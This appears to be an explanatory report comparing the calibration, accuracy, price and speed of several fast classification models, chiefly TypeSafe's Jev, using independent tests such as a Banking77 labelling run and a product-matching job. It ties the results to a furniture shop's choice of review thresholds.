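Suppose the larger models label 90% of the shop's messages correctly, and Jev agrees with them on 90%. Jev's accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if it differs only where they are right, to 100%, if it differs only where they are wrong and is right each time. Agreement is 90% in both cases, so measuring it could never show that Jev was better than the larger models.

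*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) quotes TypeSafe as saying that it uses the largest models' predictions as "reference probabilities". If those models are overconfident, a model that matches them perfectly will be overconfident too. Islam found no calibration measurements in the launch post.

The speed comparison also depends on the chat model and how much it writes. Almeida gives a range of 3 to 329 seconds for frontier models and claims that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster at the same level of intelligence. But when Jevals sent a support ticket with four questions to Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Jev answered in 0.45 seconds and Gemini took 1.38 seconds, about three times as long. Tang and Zheng also found that TypeSafe's comparison software prompts chat models to write out their probabilities, which takes extra tokens.

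### The rivals and their own figures

OpenAI's Decisions API became generally available on October 22. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as up to ten times faster than using the same model, GPT-6 Luna, through the company's usual interface. That figure is a best case and doesn't compare the API with other decision models. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, the API can check a condition, choose from fixed options or score text and images against a rubric. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as 10 cents per million input tokens, more than twice Jev's.

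In October, Perplexity charged $0.01 per million input tokens for one of its two decision models and $0.02 for the other (EconoTimes, *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02*, 2026). These prices were 76% and 52% below Jev's. A month later, Perplexity released Decider v1.3. *黄仁勋「每天都在用」的 Perplexity 开始重构 Attention，把「判断」做成了一个独立模型* (郑, 2026) reports that it was 91.6% accurate on 63 classification tasks and cost 61% less than Jev. The 61% figure matches neither October discount, so it must reflect either a different price or the cost per task.

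Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) presents Clef and Clef-flash as open-source models, together with a service for fine-tuning them by reinforcement learning on a customer's own data. According to Cloudflare's information page for the model, *clef*, Clef is a further-trained version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8, and its licence lets a shop run it on its own server. The shop could then read unrounded probabilities. But fine-tuning Clef with a reward that counted only right answers could make it overconfident again.

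Liquid AI released d1.2 and the more expensive d1.2-ultra on November 16. Both models can select every option that applies and give each its own probability, which would suit the furniture shop's message about a missing parcel and a double charge. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) is the only one of these launch posts to compare several providers' calibration. The company tested five models on 22,505 questions from 13 benchmarks.

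The table combines those results with list prices. The third column assumes 1,800 input tokens per message, roughly what Islam's bill for Jev implies. Islam's requests were probably that long because each one had to list 77 possible labels.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost per million messages | Calibration error in Liquid AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid d1.2-ultra | $0.042 | $76 | 0.8 points |
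| Liquid d1.2 | $0.02 | $36 | 1.2 points |
| Jev 1.14 | $0.042 | $76 | 2.7 points |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | $0.01 or $0.02 in October | $18 or $36 | 3.7 points |
| OpenAI Decisions (GPT-6 Luna) | $0.10 | $180 | 7.2 points |

Liquid AI chose the benchmarks and its own models came first, so an independent test could easily give a different order. A single figure for 13 benchmarks can also hide errors that cancel out. Tang and Zheng describe a study of Jev in which ECE was 0.047 for all the benchmarks combined, but the median ECE for individual benchmarks was 0.168.

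Liquid AI also reports that d1.2-ultra scores 75 on the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, two points more than the previous best decision model.

### Verne's test on messages to a bank

Islam, a data engineer at Verne, ran the test that most resembles the furniture shop's task. On September 30, 2026, Jev 1.13 sorted 1,232 messages from the public dataset Banking77 into its 77 categories. The test cost 9.4 cents. Jev was right on 79.5% of the messages, and its average confidence was 88.1%. The second row of the table is derived from the other two rows.

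| Confidence | Share of messages | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41% | 1.00 | 97.5% |
| Below 1.0 | 59% | 0.80 | 67% |
| All messages | 100% | 0.88 | 79.5% |

Jev's highest confidence scores were therefore fairly reliable, but its lower ones were not. Answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. The ECE was 0.086, the same as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Jev must have been overconfident across almost the whole range. The gap's margin of error is only about two percentage points, so chance can't explain it.

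A single temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages reduced the median ECE on the other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels the median was 0.058, so labelling more messages barely helped. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 by chance on a test of this size with about ten bins, so most of the remaining error is probably real miscalibration. A correction with more parameters might remove some of it.

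Rounding makes Jev's probabilities harder to correct. Temperature scaling uses the logarithms of the probabilities, and zero has no logarithm, so a developer has to replace each zero with a small number first. Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly 0 on 6.2% of the messages, almost a third of those it got wrong. Showing staff Jev's second choice wouldn't help with these messages. Some of the zeros may only be the result of rounding, because 76 unlikely categories could each have a probability just below 0.005, which would round to 0, and still add up to more than a third.

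Islam recommends choosing a threshold by measuring accuracy on one's own labelled messages. With a threshold that makes accepted labels right 95% of the time, 58% to 60% of the messages could skip human review. At the furniture shop's prices of $1 per review and $4 per mistake, accepting the labels on 590 of 1,000 messages and reviewing the rest would cost about $118 in mistakes and $410 in reviews. The total of $528 compares with $820 for accepting every label and $1,000 for reviewing every message. Jev could therefore save the shop money despite its overconfidence, provided the shop had labelled enough messages to find the threshold.

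Banking77 has been public for years, and TypeSafe doesn't disclose its training data, so Jev may have seen these messages before. If so, its accuracy on a shop's private messages could be lower. Prior exposure wouldn't easily explain the overconfidence, though, because a model that had memorized the labels should have made fewer mistakes. Errors in the dataset's labels would lower Jev's measured accuracy and make it look more overconfident than it is. Verne does engineering work for clients, so it benefits if companies decide they need help with Jev. But the result is easy to check, because the data are public and the test costs less than ten cents.

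### Tests that found different errors

Rafe and Das found almost the opposite problem in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), where Jev extracted facts from Texas police reports of car crashes. Compared with human labels, its probabilities were not extreme enough. The best Platt correction multiplied the log odds by about 1.63. Ignoring the constant it also adds, this would change 0.80 to 0.91 and 0.05 to 0.008. The multiplier is equivalent to a temperature of 0.61, whereas an overconfident model needs a temperature above 1. A correction fitted on the crash reports would therefore have worsened Jev's calibration on the bank messages. On the crash reports, correction reduced ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

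Those errors look small partly because most of the facts were rare. Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the statements were true, while human labelers marked 2.7% as true. An ECE of 0.02 can be a large error when the rate to estimate is only 0.03.

Another user asked Jev to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev chose 1 every time, with an average probability of 0.829, and was right on 19% of the rolls, close to the 17% expected by chance. The task is artificial, but it shows that Jev can assign a high probability to an answer even when the text contains nothing to justify it.

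In a larger study, Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev with 19 chat models on social-science texts. Jev did worse than the best chat model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of F1, but cost 44 times less. Its confidence was better calibrated than the stated confidence of most chat models, though three did better. Fitting a single temperature made some of the cheap chat models better calibrated than Jev.

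### Six models on 100 conversation logs

In October, Husain and Saha compared decision models from five providers: Jev 1.13, Perplexity's Decider 1.1, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions service. They used 100 logs of an AI agent that helps people rent apartments. Human reviewers had marked whether each log contained a failure, such as a missed handoff to a person, and each model gave the probability that a log contained one.

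For an automatic alert, Husain and Saha wanted precision and recall of at least 80% each. Only Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's service could reach this at some threshold; Jev could not. OpenAI's scores separated failures from sound logs best. Husain and Saha then chose the threshold with the best F1 for each model on some of the logs and tested it on the others. This helped d1 and Clef Flash more than the three qualifying models, but neither met the 80% requirement.

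OpenAI's service had the highest calibration error in Liquid AI's test but the best discrimination here. The two tests used different data, but the results are compatible because calibration and discrimination are separate properties. A shop with labelled messages might prefer such a model because it could use the labels to correct the probabilities itself.

With only 100 logs, small differences between these models could be due to chance. If 40 of the logs contained failures, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a model just below the requirement could be better than one just above it. Jev also received a restructured version of the prompt, which could have helped or hurt it. Husain sells a course on evaluating AI systems, so he has an interest in showing that evaluation matters but no obvious reason to favour one provider.

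Husain and Saha left out latency because it depended on factors they couldn't control. That is reasonable for a test of accuracy, but speed is a main selling point of these products.

### Jev in real use

paddo used Jev on 9,081 uncertain product matches in a price-comparison service, a queue too long for people to review. Jev judged whether each pair of listings described the same product. The software accepted a match at a probability of 0.8 or more, rejected it at 0.2 or less, and left the rest for a person:

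| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4,443 | 49% |
| Accepted | 1,952 | 21% |
| Left for a person | 2,686 | 30% |

The job cost 32 cents and took 13 minutes and 22 seconds with six requests running at once. If six requests were always running, each took about 0.53 seconds on average, slightly longer than TypeSafe's upper figure. Tang and Zheng found that most studies reported median times between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds.

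paddo checked 50 of the results by hand and agreed with all 20 rejections in the sample. Two of the 20 accepted matches were arguable. The sample is too small to show that the rejections are safe, because even if 14% of them were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in 20. That would mean more than 600 wrong rejections in the full set. paddo also knew Jev's answer when checking each pair, which makes agreement more likely, and says plainly that 50 pairs can't test calibration.

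Giving the same answer every time doesn't make Jev right either. *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026) describes a hand in which Jev held a straight and had the information that its opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. In all five runs, Jev answered that it was ahead. This was a single poker position, so it doesn't show how often Jev makes such mistakes.

Many users plan to send Jev's low-confidence answers to a larger model. In one test of judging AI answers, this cascade scored 92.5, compared with 93.1 for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 57% as much. The cascade worked less well when the two models made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev on judging answers against written criteria. On the errors Jev was most confident about, larger models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. Raising the confidence threshold so that these answers also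 go to a larger model would add cost without correcting many labels.

Later research also found that results depended on the task. *Jev-ToM* (October 2026) cites a study of 37 datasets in which Jev did well on many tasks but worse with some sets of labels. It also cites a study of AI agents in which Jev made individual decisions quickly but could be less successful over a long series of them.

Most of the independent tests were of versions that providers have already replaced. By mid-November, Jev had moved from version 1.13 to 1.14, Decider from 1.1 to 1.3, and Liquid's models from d1 to d1.2. The shop would therefore have to recheck its threshold or temperature after each update. Once it has a set of labelled messages, it could repeat a test the size of Verne's for about ten cents.
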